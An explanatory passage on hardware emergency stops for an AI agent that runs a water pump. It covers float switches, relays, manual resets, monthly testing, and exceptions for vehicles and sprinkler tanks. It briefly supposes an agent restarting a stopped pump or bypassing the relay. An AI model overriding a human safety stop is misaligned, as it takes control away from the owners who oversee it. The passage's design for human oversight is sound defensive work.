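Whatever the approval rule, the owner needs a way to stop the pump even when the agent, the gateway and the controller have all failed. A float switch near the tank's rim could cut the motor's power through its own relay, with no software involved. A button on the wall could operate the same relay for faults the float can't detect, such as filling from the wrong source.

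The power should stay off until a person resets it at the pump. An agent may interpret the stopped pump as a fault and try to restart it, which would be sensible in most other situations. The agent shouldn't be able to change the float's height or bypass the relay either.

Somebody also has to test the stop regularly. A float switch that has hung unused for three years may have stuck, and a controller that reports a speed of 0 won't reveal it. Lifting the float by hand once a month while the pump is running takes a few minutes. It also gives the operators practice in restarting the pump, a skill Bainbridge would expect them to lose otherwise.

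Stopping some machines isn't safe. An aircraft has to stay in the air, and the stalled cars in San Francisco had stopped where ambulances needed to pass. California has since adopted rules that require companies to direct their vehicles out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an order and give access to a manual override, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. The pump may also need an exception if its tank supplies a building's fire sprinklers, because cutting the power during a fire could do far more damage than an overflow.
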